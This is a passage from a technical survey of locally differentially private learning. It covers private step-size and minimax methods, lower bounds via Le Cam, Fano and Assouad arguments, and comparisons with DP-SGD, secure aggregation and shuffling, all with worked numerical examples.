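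The magnitude comes from a gambling strategy. A gambler starts with a fixed sum and stakes money on a series of coins, and the stake in each round is m. The coin's outcome is the extent to which the negative of the report points along q. A strategy that guarantees high winnings also guarantees a low excess risk, whatever the distance to θ*. BANCO's stake after t rounds is the average, over all β in a fixed interval around zero, of

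β·exp(βS − β²t(σ²/2 + L²)),

where S is the sum of the outcomes so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the outcomes keep favouring one direction, S grows steadily and the stake grows exponentially, so θ can travel far in few steps. The second term in the exponent discounts S by the amount that noise alone could produce.

Earlier betting strategies relied on the gambler never going into debt. Privacy noise makes this impossible to guarantee, because it can make a single coin outcome arbitrarily bad. Jun and Orabona therefore require the condition on the gambler's wealth to hold only on average over the noise. They also had to get around a theorem showing that such methods suffer an exponentially large penalty when gradients can be any size. The theorem assumes an adversary chooses the gradients, and random noise of known variance is much less harmful.

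With noise that depends only on length and L = 1, BANCO's excess risk after one pass is at most of order

(d‖θ*‖/(ε√n))·√(ln(1 + d²‖θ*‖n/ε²)),

plus a term of order 1/n. Apart from the logarithm, this is the rate of perfectly tuned gradient descent. In the running example with ‖θ*‖ = 10, the square root is about 5, which is roughly the cost of a tenfold error in the step size. The constants hidden in the bound could move this either way, but BANCO looks most useful when the learner's guess could be wrong by much more than that. Half-space reports also meet the method's conditions because their length is bounded, and they would replace d in the rate by √d.

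### Participants with different privacy levels

Suppose that one hospital's patients insist on ε = 0.5 while another's accept ε = 1. Song and colleagues asked which group a learner should use first. For a linear loss with a penalty of (h/2)‖θ‖² and step sizes c/t, the answer depends on c. The noise in step t enters θ multiplied by c/t, and each later step s shrinks it by a factor of 1 − ch/s. By the end of the run, its weight is approximately

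c·t^(ch−1)/n^(ch).

If c is less than 1/h, this weight falls with t, so early noise does more harm and the learner should begin with the cleaner data. If c is greater than 1/h, late noise does more harm and the learner should begin with the noisier data. At c = 1/h every step has the same weight, so the order makes no difference.

A bigger gain comes from giving each group its own step size. When step sizes vary, the derivation at the start of this section bounds the excess risk of the step-weighted average of the θₜ by

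(R² + Σηₜ²Bₜ²)/(2Σηₜ),

where Bₜ is the length of report t. The best choice makes ηₜ proportional to 1/Bₜ², and the bound becomes R/√(Σ1/Bₜ²). Let each hospital contribute half a million people, with half-space sampling and d = 100. The reports at ε = 0.5 have length 51L. Using only the ε = 1 hospital gives a bound of 0.038·LR. Adding the other hospital with the same step size makes the result worse, 0.041·LR, and adding it with the right step size improves it to 0.034·LR.

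This may explain conflicting advice about whether to use very noisy data. Earlier work had recommended discarding data above some noise threshold. In their experiments, Song and colleagues found that the noisy data very often helped at some step size, but that their rule, which relies on an upper bound on the noise, did not always find that step size.

### Constraints, multipliers and the dual variables

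Some problems have a second set of variables for the learner to adjust. A lender might want an accurate model whose rate of refusals is no more than 2 percentage points higher for one group than for another. The standard approach is to minimise

R(θ) + λ·(c(θ) − 0.02)

over θ while maximising it over a multiplier λ ≥ 0, where c(θ) is the gap between the groups. The learner takes descent steps on θ, the primal variable, and ascent steps on λ, the dual variable, so the multiplier rises for as long as the model breaks the constraint. The solution is a saddle point, a minimum in one variable and a maximum in the other.

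The gradient with respect to θ has d coordinates, while the gradient with respect to λ is a single number, c(θ) − 0.02. *Differentially Private SGDA for Minimax Problems* (2022) accordingly adds noise to both updates but sets the two noise levels separately. In *Bring Your Own Algorithm for Optimal Differentially Private Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2022), the squared error that privacy noise causes in the dual solution is proportional to the number of dual variables. This error is small with a handful of constraints but much larger when each of thousands of groups has its own weight.

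Both of these papers concern central privacy. Bassily, Guzmán and Menart (2023) also study central privacy in *Differentially Private Algorithms for the Stochastic Saddle Point Problem with Optimal Rates*, and prove that the combined error in the two sets of variables can be as small as 1/√n + √d/(nε), up to logarithmic factors. That is nearly the best possible rate for minimisation alone, so the dual variables add little error under central privacy.

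In the local model, the learner can get the dual information with only a small increase in the excess-risk bound by asking some people for it and the rest for gradients. Suppose the constraint value is the average of one number between −1 and 1 from each person. If everyone in the running example spends 0.9 of their ε on the gradient and 0.1 on this number, the bound rises by about 10%, and the constraint value has a standard error of up to 0.02 over the whole run. If instead one person in twenty reports only the constraint number, at ε = 1, and everyone else reports only a gradient, the bound rises by less than 3% and the standard error is about 0.01.

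Rates within small groups are much harder to estimate. If a group makes up 5% of the population and everyone's reports hide who belongs to it, the learner must divide the estimate by 0.05. An error of 0.01 then becomes an error of 0.2 in the group's refusal rate, which is far too large to check a 2-point limit.

Multipliers also make the gradient in θ longer. If the gradient of the constraint can be as long as L, the combined gradient can have length (1 + λ)L, and B grows in proportion. Allowing λ to reach 5 would require reports six times as long and so 36 times as many people. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) also limits the multipliers, but for a different reason. The constraints may be non-convex, and with unlimited multipliers it can be intractable even to find a θ at which the inner maximum is finite. For T steps of descent and ascent,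 the paper proves convergence to an approximately stationary point with an error of roughly

√(1 + τ_θ)/T^(1/4) + τ_θ + √τ_λ + 1/√T,

where τ_θ and τ_λ measure the errors in the primal and dual gradients. Running for longer removes the first and last terms but not the middle two. The square root means that a small dual error matters more than its size suggests, since τ_λ = 0.01 contributes about 0.1.

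### Noise in a network with no central learner

In decentralised training, each computer in the network (an agent) keeps its own copy of the parameters θ and can send its neighbours both its parameters and its gradients. Hiding only the parameters or only the gradients may not be enough to protect privacy.

Maithripala, Qiu and Lin (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Differentially Private Gradient Tracking for Distributed Optimization via Local Updates*, study gradient tracking, a method in which each agent keeps a second vector, the tracker, that estimates the average gradient over the whole network. An agent updates its tracker by adding the change in its own gradient since the previous step and mixing the tracker with those of its neighbours. Although the agents communicate only at every second step, an eavesdropper who knows the step size and the network's mixing weights can reconstruct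 every gradient exactly, including those from the silent steps. The change in an agent's parameters during a silent step, divided by the step size, gives its tracker, and the gradients follow by subtraction.

The remedy is to add Laplace noise to both the parameters and the tracker before sending them, with a scale that shrinks geometrically over time. The two kinds of noise have different effects. Noise in the parameters pushes the agents off course for a while, but the gradients at their new positions pull them back. Noise in the tracker is permanent, because the tracker is a running sum and nothing later subtracts the noise. The agents therefore converge to the minimum of

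Σfᵢ(x) + ⟨Δ, x⟩,

where fᵢ is agent i's loss and Δ is the total of all the tracker noise. For strongly convex losses, the distance from this point to the true optimum is proportional to the length of Δ, at most. Leaving the tracker without noise would remove the error, but it would also make the privacy loss infinite.

The method can guarantee pure ε-differential privacy for the whole infinite run because the influence of one agent's private data on its messages fades faster than the noise does. However, two versions of an agent's loss count as neighbouring data only if they differ by a linear function with a limited slope. In the paper's simulation, five agents in a ring estimated ten parameters at ε = 1 with a slope limit of only 0.01. The method had a lower error per round of communication than an earlier private method that had no silent steps.

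In *DPDL* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours without noise. The neighbours compute gradients at those parameters on their own data, clip them, add Gaussian noise and send them back. The agent also adds noise to its own gradient before using it. Sending the parameters would reveal nothing further if they depended on the data only through noisy gradients, which is why the learner in the local protocol can publish every θₜ. Maithripala and colleagues' agents do not meet this condition because they update their parameters with their own exact gradients. *DPDL* does not fully meet it either, because an agent decides how to combine its neighbours' gradients by comparing them with a noise-free copy of its own, and that choice affects the parameters it sends next.

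## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

With half-space sampling or PrivUnit, stochastic gradient descent has an excess risk of order LR√d/(ε√n) for ε up to 1, compared with LR/√n without privacy. A minimax lower bound shows that no other randomiser, or learner that uses the reports differently, can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor. For every ε-LDP protocol, there is some population on which the error is at least of this order. That population can differ from one protocol to another, and a protocol may do much better on other populations.

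### Telling two populations apart

Suppose each person holds +1 or −1 and the learner wants the population mean. Consider two possible populations, one with mean δ and one with mean −δ. If the learner's estimate is within δ of the truth, its sign shows which population the reports came from. So if the reports look nearly the same under both populations, no learner can be that accurate. Le Cam's method, a standard tool in statistics, makes this exact. The worst-case expected squared error is at least

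(δ²/2)·(1 − V),

where V is the total variation distance between the reports from the two populations, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. It is 0 if the reports have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

Local privacy keeps V small. Let T be the total variation distance between the two populations, which is δ here, and let m(z) be the lowest probability of a report z under any private value. By the definition of ε-LDP, every private value produces z with probability between m(z) and e^ε·m(z). Replacing one population with the other changes the values of a fraction T of the people, so it changes the probability of z by at most T(e^ε − 1)·m(z). Since z has probability at least m(z) under either population, the relative change is at most T(e^ε − 1).

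The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or average log-likelihood ratio, measures how much evidence one report gives about which population is the real one. It is at most the average square of the relative change:

divergence per report ≤ (e^ε − 1)²·T².

Duchi and colleagues prove a bound of this form in *Minimax Optimal Procedures*, with an extra factor of up to 4. The divergences of successive reports add up, even if each question depends on earlier reports, because each person brings fresh data and each randomiser satisfies the definition. Pinsker's inequality then gives V ≤ δ(e^ε − 1)√(n/2). Choosing δ so that the right-hand side is one half makes the worst-case squared error at least

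1/(8n(e^ε − 1)²).

For a million people at ε = 0.1, the typical error is therefore at least 0.0034, more than three times the 0.001 that honest answers give. Randomised response has an error of about 0.02, so the best possible error is between 0.0034 and 0.02. At ε = 1 the formula gives only 0.0002, which is less than the ordinary sampling error, so the bound is uninformative. Lower bounds of this kind show how the error must depend on n, ε and d, but their constants are usually loose.

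For the median example, Duchi and colleagues show that the best possible excess risk is between r/(20ε√n) and 6r/(ε√n) for large n, if the median lies between −r and r and ε is at most 1. Gradient descent with randomised signs achieves the upper bound.

### Rare values cost more

The private bound depends on T², the square of the fraction of people whose data differ between the two populations. Without privacy, the evidence can grow in proportion to T. Local privacy therefore reduces accuracy especially when the evidence comes from a few unusual people.

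Suppose a small fraction π of people hold the number 1/√π in one population and −1/√π in the other, and everyone else holds 0. The variance is at most 1, and the mean is √π or −√π. Without privacy, the learner needs to see only one non-zero number, which takes about 1/π people. Under LDP, the divergence between a report's distributions in the two populations is at most (e^ε − 1)²π², so the learner needs about 1/(ε²π²) people. With n people, it cannot distinguish the two populations when π is much below 1/(ε√n). The squared error is then of order 1/(ε√n), compared with 1/n without privacy. Ignoring constants, the typical error with a million people at ε = 1 is about 0.03, compared with 0.001 without privacy.

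Duchi and colleagues show that Laplace noise achieves this rate if participants first clip their numbers at (nε²)^(1/4), which is about 32 here. If the learner knows only that the data have finite variance, no clipping threshold recovers the usual rate, so some of the accuracy lost to long gradients is unavoidable.

Estimating a whole distribution is harder for the same reason. In *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds*, Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright study a probability density on an interval whose slope is bounded. The best squared error shrinks as n^(−2/3) without privacy, but only as (nε²)^(−1/2) under LDP. A learner can estimate such a density with a histogram, but finer bins hold fewer people each. For a fixed list of d categories, LDP reduces the effective sample size from n to about nε²/d, and a version of Warner's randomised response is optimal up to a constant.

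### Where the factor of d comes from

Suppose each person holds a vector of length L whose d entries are each L/√d or −L/√d. The entries are independent, and each is positive with probability either (1 + δ)/2 or (1 − δ)/2. These choices give 2^d possible populations, and the learner has to work out whether each entry is more likely to be positive or negative. Assouad's method, another standard tool, treats this as d separate guessing problems and adds up the mistakes.

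Without privacy, one person's vector gives evidence of order δ² about every entry, or dδ² in total. A private report cannot do this, because at small ε it is roughly a noisy answer to a single yes-or-no question about the vector. By Bessel's inequality, the squares of the answer's correlations with the d independent signs add up to at most 1, so it cannot be strongly correlated with many of them. For example, the answer to "is entry 37 positive?" has a correlation of 1 with that entry's sign and 0 with the others. When d = 100, the answer to "are most entries positive?", which resembles half-space sampling, has a correlation of about 0.08 with each sign, and the squares add up to about 0.6.

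A report therefore provides evidence of order ε²δ² in total, or ε²δ²/d per entry on average. Until nε²δ²/d reaches a constant, the learner gets a sizeable fraction of the signs wrong. Putting this family of populations into the private Assouad bound of Duchi and colleagues gives a squared error of at least

L²d/(32n(e^ε − 1)²)

for the mean, once n is large enough for δ to be at most 1.

The same argument covers learning. Take the loss −⟨x, θ⟩, with θ in a ball of radius R. The best θ points in the direction of the mean, and each sign that the learner gets wrong adds at least LRδ/(2d) to the excess risk. The worst-case excess risk is then at least

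LR√d/(23(e^ε − 1)√n).

For ε up to 1, the lower bound matches the guarantee for half-space sampling except for the constant. In the running example, the lower bound is about 0.00026·LR and the guarantee is 0.027·LR, a gap of about 100 times. Much of that gap probably comes from the proof. Half-space reports are already nearly as short as unbiased ε-LDP reports can be, so a large improvement would have to come from biased reports or from something other than averaging.

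### From log d to d

In some problems without privacy, extra parameters cost very little. Suppose each entry of the gradient is at most L in size, and the absolute values of the parameters add up to at most r. The best excess risk without privacy is of order rL√(log 2d)/√n. In *Privacy Aware Learning*, Duchi and colleagues prove that under ε-LDP, for ε up to about 1, it is of order

(√d/ε)·rL·√(log 2d)/√n,

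with matching upper and lower bounds. Mirror descent achieves it.

To reach a given accuracy, the learner needs a number of people proportional to log(2d) without privacy and to d·log(2d)/ε² with privacy, where d is the number of parameters. Going from 100 to 10,000 parameters multiplies the required sample by about 1.9 without privacy and by about 190 with it.

The logarithm appears because the best θ may put all its weight on a single parameter, which the learner has to identify. That parameter can have either sign, so there are 2d candidates, and finding the right one takes about log 2d nats of information. Fano's method applies this reasoning to choosing one candidate among many. Privacy adds the factor of d because the participants don't know which entry matters either, so on average only 1/d of the evidence in a report concerns that entry.

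Duchi and colleagues find the same effect when estimating a mean that is zero in all but one of its d entries. If every entry of the data has an absolute value of at most 1, the squared error with n people is of order d·log(2d)/(n(e^ε − 1)²) under LDP for small ε, compared with log(d)/n without privacy. The mean can therefore be estimated without privacy even when there are exponentially more entries than people, but a non-interactive LDP protocol fails in the worst case once there are about as many entries as people.

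For logistic regression with d features that are each +1 or −1, they prove that the squared error in the coefficients is at least

d²/(4n(e^ε − 1)²)

in the worst case. The bound stops growing at d/4, which it reaches when n is below d/(e^ε − 1)², or about 34 people in the running example. With a million people it is about 0.0008, while half-space reports give an error of about 1.2 when the true coefficients are near zero. Both grow as d²/(nε²) for small ε, whereas the error without privacy grows only as d/n.

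### What interaction can change

A lower bound proved only for non-interactive protocols does not apply to gradient descent, which is sequentially interactive. The private version of Fano's method is limited in this way, though Duchi and colleagues conjecture that its main inequality also holds with interaction. In *Privacy Aware Learning*, the lower bound that allows interaction assumes that participants use the optimal randomiser for a box of fixed size, while the lower bound for arbitrary ε-LDP randomisers assumes no interaction. The paper leaves open whether an interactive protocol could beat the second bound.

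The Assouad argument above already covers protocols that question each person once. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, extended the bounds to learners who return to the same people as often as they like, provided that the whole record of messages is private. They started from earlier results about computers with limited bandwidth. If n computers each hold one vector with independent entries of size about 1, and each sends I bits on average, the squared error of the estimated mean is at least of order (d/n)·max(d/I, 1). Duchi and Rogers prove that an ε-LDP record contains at most about min(ε, ε²) nats of information about each person's data. Using this in place of I gives an error of at least order

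d²/(n·min(ε, ε²)),

until ε is about d and the bound reaches the ordinary d/n. For logistic regression with many participants, they prove a lower bound of the same order on the excess risk. The bounds also hold under several weaker definitions of privacy, including (ε, δ) with a small enough δ, so these relaxations do not improve the rate.

| Argument | What the learner must identify | Protocols covered |
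|---|---|---|
| Private Le Cam | One of two populations | Each person answers once, interaction allowed |
| Private Fano | One of many populations | Non-interactive |
| Private Assouad | The signs of d quantities | Each person answers once, interaction allowed |
| Duchi and Rogers | The signs of d independent quantities | Fully interactive |

Proofs of this kind need care because interaction makes the reports depend on one another. In *Interactive Inference under Information Constraints*, Acharya, Canonne and colleagues (2020) found gaps in earlier proofs of tight bounds for estimating a distribution interactively, and developed a method that handles the dependence. *Unified Lower Bounds for Interactive High-Dimensional Estimation under Information Constraints* (2020) gives general interactive bounds for estimating means and distributions, with matching upper bounds.

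In mean estimation, interaction does not improve the worst-case rate, because the learner can collect all the reports at once. For general convex losses, Dagan and Feldman's exponential bound implies that the learner needs interaction to get near the lower bound. Interaction can also help with simpler tasks, such as a natural hypothesis-testing problem given by Acharya and colleagues.

### Are worst cases the right measure?

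Minimax bounds describe the hardest population in a class, which may look nothing like a real one. Duchi and Ruan (2018) illustrate this in *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation* with logistic regression on a single feature. The worst case is a coefficient of zero, because the feature then doesn't help predict the label and no model beats random guessing. People train models hoping to do much better than that, and without privacy the problem gets easier as the coefficient grows.

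One way to measure the difficulty of a particular population P₀ is to find the alternative population that is hardest to separate from it and ask how well the best method for that pair can do. For a one-dimensional quantity, the answer depends on how far the quantity can move when the population changes by a total variation distance of at most about 1/(ε√n). Classical statistics has a similar rule, but it uses the Hellinger distance and a radius of 1/√n. No method can beat the private limit at one population without doing worse at another.

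The change of distance matters most for problems that are easy without privacy. Suppose the learner wants to estimate the fraction of people with some condition. If the true fraction is one half, a million honest answers give a standard error of 0.0005, and randomised response at ε = 1 gives about 0.0011. If the true fraction is one in a thousand, honest answers give an error of 0.00003, because nearly everyone gives the same answer. Randomised response still gives about 0.001, as large as the fraction itself. The total variation distance between two populations equals the difference between their fractions, whether the condition is rare or common, so the private problem is no easier for a rare condition.

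Duchi and Ruan find the same for binomial logistic regression, where the difficulty of private estimation does not depend on the true coefficient. So the worst-case bounds are not as pessimistic as they look. Compared with ordinary statistics, local privacy often loses more accuracy on easy problems than on hard ones. Duchi and Ruan's theory still helps in choosing a method, because it gives the best accuracy that a method tuned to the population at hand could achieve. For several families of models, they construct methods that reach this limit by using the first reports to get a rough estimate and then changing the randomiser.

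### When the price falls

All the bounds that contain a factor of d assume that the learner knows nothing about how the d coordinates are related. Duchi and Rogers give an extreme example in which the learner knows exactly how they are related. Each participant holds either a known vector b, whose entries are all +1 or −1, or its negative, and so needs to randomise only one bit. The squared error for the whole mean is then of order d/(n·min(ε², 1)), which has no extra factor of d compared with the non-private error.

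In the second example, the mean of normally distributed data is zero except in one unknown entry. With enough people, a learner can first find that entry and then ask everyone else about it alone. Suppose the non-zero mean is 0.3, the variance is 1 and d = 100. Of a million people, half split into 100 groups of 5,000, one for each entry, and each person reports the sign of their group's entry by randomised response at ε = 1. Each group's estimate has an error of about 0.04, so 0.3 stands out. The other half million then report the sign of that entry, which gives an error of about 0.004. Spreading everyone evenly over the 100 entries would have given an error of about 0.03. The two-stage method would miss a mean of 0.01, and the worst-case bound comes from small values like that.

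A learner who knows in advance that the gradients lie in a k-dimensional subspace can have participants randomise only their k coordinates within it. With k = 10, half-space reports have a squared length of 70L² instead of 730L², and the effective sample size in the running example rises from about 1,400 to about 14,000. Public data of a similar kind might reveal such a subspace. Any part of the average gradient outside the subspace becomes a bias that adding participants does not remove.

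The loss of accuracy is also smaller if only part of the data is sensitive. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy*, study the case where a person's features are public and only the label, one of K possible values, is private. Their randomiser sends a set of labels that independently includes the true label with probability ½ and each other label with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). Changing the true label changes the probability of any set by a factor of at most e^ε.

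The learner knows the features, so it can compute the gradient that the person would have sent under each of the K labels. At ε = 1 it multiplies each gradient by 3.16 if the label is in the set and by −1.16 if it is not, and adds them up. For a wrong label, the average weight is zero, and for the true label it is 1, so the total is unbiased. The best possible excess risk, up to constants, is

- LR√K/(ε√n) for ε up to 1,
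- LR√(K/e^ε)/√n for ε between 1 and ln K,
- LR/√n for larger ε, the same as without privacy.

An earlier ε-LDP method's error grew in proportion to K, not √K. The lower bound holds even for fully interactive protocols, provided n is large enough compared with K².

The number of parameters does not appear in these rates. With ten labels at ε = 1, the combined gradient has an expected squared length of at most 48L², which gives an excess-risk bound of 0.007·LR in the running example, compared with 0.025·LR for PrivUnit on the whole gradient. With only two labels, ordinary randomised response reduces these bounds to 4.7L² and 0.002·LR. At d = 100, PrivUnit has the better risk bound above about 170 labels, and it also protects the features.

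The participants can also send their randomised labels all at once. The learner has the true features, so it can compute an unbiased gradient at any θ and reuse the same reports for any number of passes. This avoids the exponential sample size that learning without interaction can otherwise require. However, the guarantee covers only the labels. As Chua and colleagues point out, if the features determine the label, anyone who sees the features can work out the label however much randomness the participant adds.

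## How does local privacy compare with global differential privacy?

A central learner sees every gradient, so it can add noise once per batch instead of once per person. In the running example, this makes privacy noise a negligible source of error instead of the main one.

### DP-SGD

The standard central method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, analysed a version that uses one person's gradient per step. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, adapted the method to neural networks. Each step of their version goes as follows:

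1. The learner forms a random batch by including each person independently with probability q, so the average batch size is b = qn.
2. It computes the gradient of each person in the batch and clips it to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds a single Gaussian noise vector with standard deviation σC in each coordinate, and divides by b.
4. It takes an ordinary gradient step with the result.

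The learner also runs an accounting procedure, which tracks the total privacy loss and gives the final ε and δ.

Suppose each noise vector has standard deviation s per coordinate. In the central model, the trusted party adds noise once to the sum of the b gradients in a batch, so the noise in the average has standard deviation s/b. In the local model, the sum contains b independent noise vectors. These partly cancel, giving a standard deviation of s√b in the sum and s/√b in the average. At b = 1,000, the noise in the average is 0.001s in the central model and 0.032s in the local model, about 32 times as much.

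Averaging over the whole population makes the gap larger. To estimate the mean in the running example, a trusted party can average the million vectors and add Gaussian noise once, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise adds about 0.0000000056 to a squared sampling error of 0.000001. Under local privacy, half-space sampling has a squared error of 0.00073.

### Accounting for many steps

DP-SGD usually goes through the data many times. It can do so at a modest total ε because an observer doesn't know who was in each batch. If a step is ε-private for the people in the batch, then for a randomly sampled population it is private with parameter

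ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)),

and δ falls to qδ. With q = 0.001 and ε = 1, the step's parameter is only 0.0017. This effect, amplification by subsampling, depends on keeping the batch secret. It gives no protection against a local learner who knows whom it asked.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta used subsampling to run an optimisation for n² steps. At each step, their method picks one of the n people at random, adds noise to that person's gradient and updates θ. Sampling divides the privacy loss of each step by about n, and repeating the step n² times multiplies the loss by about √(n²) = n, so the two effects cancel up to logarithmic factors.

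In the running example with δ = 10⁻¹², each noisy gradient has an expected squared length of about 3.7 million·L², which is 5,000 times that of a half-space report. But the learner takes a trillion steps instead of a million, so the squared length divided by the number of steps, which determines the error bound, is about 200 times smaller than in the local protocol. The bound applies to the average loss on the people in the data set, not on new people. A trillion steps is impractical, which is one reason to use batches.

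Abadi and colleagues improved the accounting. The privacy loss of a step is the logarithm of the ratio between the output's likelihoods on two data sets that differ in one person. It is random because the noise is random. The advanced composition formula uses only a bound on this loss, so it ignores how rarely the loss comes near the bound. Their moments accountant instead tracks

α(λ) = ln E[exp(λ · privacy loss)]

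for a range of values of λ. These quantities add up over the steps, and Markov's inequality converts the total into a guarantee, with δ equal to the smallest value of exp(α(λ) − λε).

For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, while advanced composition gives 9.34. Each person takes part about 100 times. If they instead sent 100 local reports within the same total ε of 1.26, dividing it equally would leave only about 0.013 for each report.

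### The rates for convex losses

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, found the best possible excess risk on new data under central privacy. Up to constants and logarithms, it is

LR·(1/√n + √(d·ln(1/δ))/(εn)).

The first term in the global bound is the sampling error, which is present even without privacy. The second is the error added by privacy, which shrinks as 1/n. Under local privacy, the added error is LR√d/(ε√n), which shrinks only as 1/√n.

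In the running example with δ = 10⁻¹², ignoring constants, the sampling term is 0.001·LR, the central privacy term is 0.00005·LR and the local privacy term is 0.01·LR. The central privacy term is about 20 times smaller than the sampling term, and the local privacy term is 10 times larger.

To reach this rate, the 2019 method must use the data more than once. For the running example, its settings give 125,000 steps with batches of about 1,400, or about 177 passes over the data. The noise vector in each step typically has length 0.05L, while the average of 1,400 half-space reports would have noise of about 0.7L. With these settings, the paper's proof gives an excess risk of at most 0.0032·LR for a sufficiently smooth loss, compared with 0.027·LR for half-space sampling. The privacy noise contributes less than 0.3% of that 0.0032·LR bound.

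The usual analysis of stochastic gradient descent fails after the first pass, because θ then depends on the data that the learner is about to reuse. The proof therefore relies on stability, meaning that replacing one person's data has little effect on the final model. Such a replacement changes the model's loss on any data point by at most ηTL²/n on average, where T is the number of steps. The model must therefore perform about as well on new people as on those it was trained on. In the running example, the stability term adds 0.00035·LR to the bound.

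Central privacy starts to reduce accuracy substantially when d·ln(1/δ) exceeds ε²n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of people. With a million people, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², that happens at about 36,000 parameters, and many neural networks have more. Under local privacy, the error from privacy exceeds the sampling error even with a handful of parameters.

The two models also differ in whether allowing a small δ improves the rate. In the global model, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta show that the best excess risk per person on the training data is of order LRd/(εn) under pure ε-privacy and LR√d/(εn), up to logarithms, under (ε, δ)-privacy. For pure privacy, they draw θ at random from Θ, giving lower probability to values with higher total loss. Duchi and Rogers proved that allowing a small δ does not improve the rate in the local model.

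### What each guarantee covers

At ε = 1, both guarantees limit how much an observer can learn about one person, but they apply to different observers. The table shows the largest factor by which seeing the output can change the observer's odds between two possible values of that person's data, ignoring the small δ.

| Observer | Central, ε = 1 | Local, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest learner | No limit, as it has the raw data | 2.7 |
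| A thief who copies the learner's records | No limit if the records include raw data | 2.7 |
| A court that orders the learner to hand over its records | No limit if the records include raw data | 2.7 |
| Someone who sees only the final model | 2.7 | 2.7, and usually much less |

A central learner can delete the raw data after training, which protects people from later thefts and court orders, but people have to trust that it has done so. Federated learning avoids collecting the raw data but gives no formal privacy guarantee by itself, as Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) point out in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*.

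The local limit holds for every question the learner could ask, so a dishonest learner cannot get around it by choosing a θ that would expose someone's gradient. However, the learner can ask the same person again, so the device must either refuse or count the second answer against its total ε.

### Why equal ε does not mean equal protection

Suppose one learner trains centrally and another locally, both at ε = 1. Someone who sees only the final model learns much less about any individual from the locally trained model, because everyone else's noise also hides that person. If people answered in a random and secret order, the shuffling formula below gives the local model a central ε of about 0.03 in the running example.

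A fairer comparison of accuracy would therefore run the central method at ε = 0.03 too. Its privacy term would then be about 0.0016·LR, which is close to the sampling error and still about six times smaller than the local term. Local privacy reduces accuracy more even when the final models are equally private, because it also protects people from the learner.

Two guarantees of the same type can also differ. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a guarantee needs to specify besides its numbers: whose or what data counts as one unit, what change to the data the guarantee covers, and how it measures the difference between outputs.

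The unit of privacy might be one training example or everything that one person contributed. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model of the same name with a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The model's training data can contain the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate units. Adding the bounds for seven copies of a short document gives ε ≤ 14.

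A differential privacy guarantee can cover adding or removing a unit, or replacing it with any other. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a unit implies only 2ε for replacing one. The LDP definition compares any two private values, which corresponds to replacement.

### Secure aggregation

Several designs come close to central accuracy without showing the learner individual gradients. One is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the learner see only the sum of many messages. Each device adds a random mask to its message, and the masks cancel in the sum.

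For example, three people hold the numbers 5, 7 and 2, and keep only the last two digits of every sum. They add masks of 31, 84 and 85, which sum to 200 and so count as zero, and send 36, 91 and 87. Each message looks random, but the messages add up to 214, whose last two digits are 14, the sum of the original numbers.

The exact sum can still reveal something about a person, so Kairouz and his co-authors have every device add a share of the noise. Where a trusted party would add noise of variance s² to the sum, each of b devices adds noise of variance s²/b, so the total noise is the same as in the central model. With suitable settings, the squared error also matches the central model's, up to constants.

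The masks work only on whole numbers. Each device clips its vector, applies a random rotation to spread it evenly over the coordinates, rounds it to whole numbers and adds noise from a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The rotation prevents a single large coordinate from overflowing the range and wrapping round to the other end. In the experiments, 16 bits per coordinate were enough to nearly match the accuracy achieved with a trusted party.

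The accuracy depends on each device's own noise being small. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and batches of 1,000, a trusted party would add noise of 7.46L per coordinate to the sum, which 1,000 devices can match together by adding only 0.24L each. That small noise is a participant's only protection if the masking fails, or if a dishonest learner runs the other 999 devices itself and subtracts their messages. An observer choosing between two opposite gradients of length L would then be wrong only about once in 90,000 tries. Participants therefore have to trust that the cryptography works and that enough of the other devices are honest.

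### Shuffling

In the shuffle model, each person sends an ε-LDP report to an intermediary, the shuffler, which removes the senders' identities and passes the reports to the learner in random order, so the learner doesn't know who sent which. Encryption can prevent the shuffler from reading the reports.

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, prove that if every report satisfies ε₀-LDP, the shuffled collection is centrally (ε, δ)-private with

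ε ≤ ln(1 + ((e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)) · (8√(e^ε₀·ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n)),

provided that ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16·ln(2/δ))). The limit on ε₀ is about 7.7 for a million people and δ = 10⁻¹².

Their proof shows that the protection comes from other people's reports. Suppose an observer wants to know whether one person's value is x or x′. By the definition of LDP, no report is more than e^ε₀ times as likely under x or x′ as under anybody else's value. Each other person's report therefore behaves, with probability e^(−ε₀), as if it came from someone holding x or x′, with equal chances of each. At ε₀ = 1, a million people produce about 368,000 such "clones". The number of clones of x typically varies by about 300 either way, which makes one additional report hard to detect. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) reviews this argument and an older analysis,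 the "privacy blanket", and connects the two.

The theorem also covers reports that depend on earlier ones, so it applies to the gradient protocol if the participants report in a random order that the learner doesn't know. The table combines the theorem with PrivUnit in the running example, at δ = 10⁻¹².

| Local ε₀ | Central ε after shuffling | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.025·LR |
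| 4 | 0.27 | 0.0066·LR |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.0041·LR |

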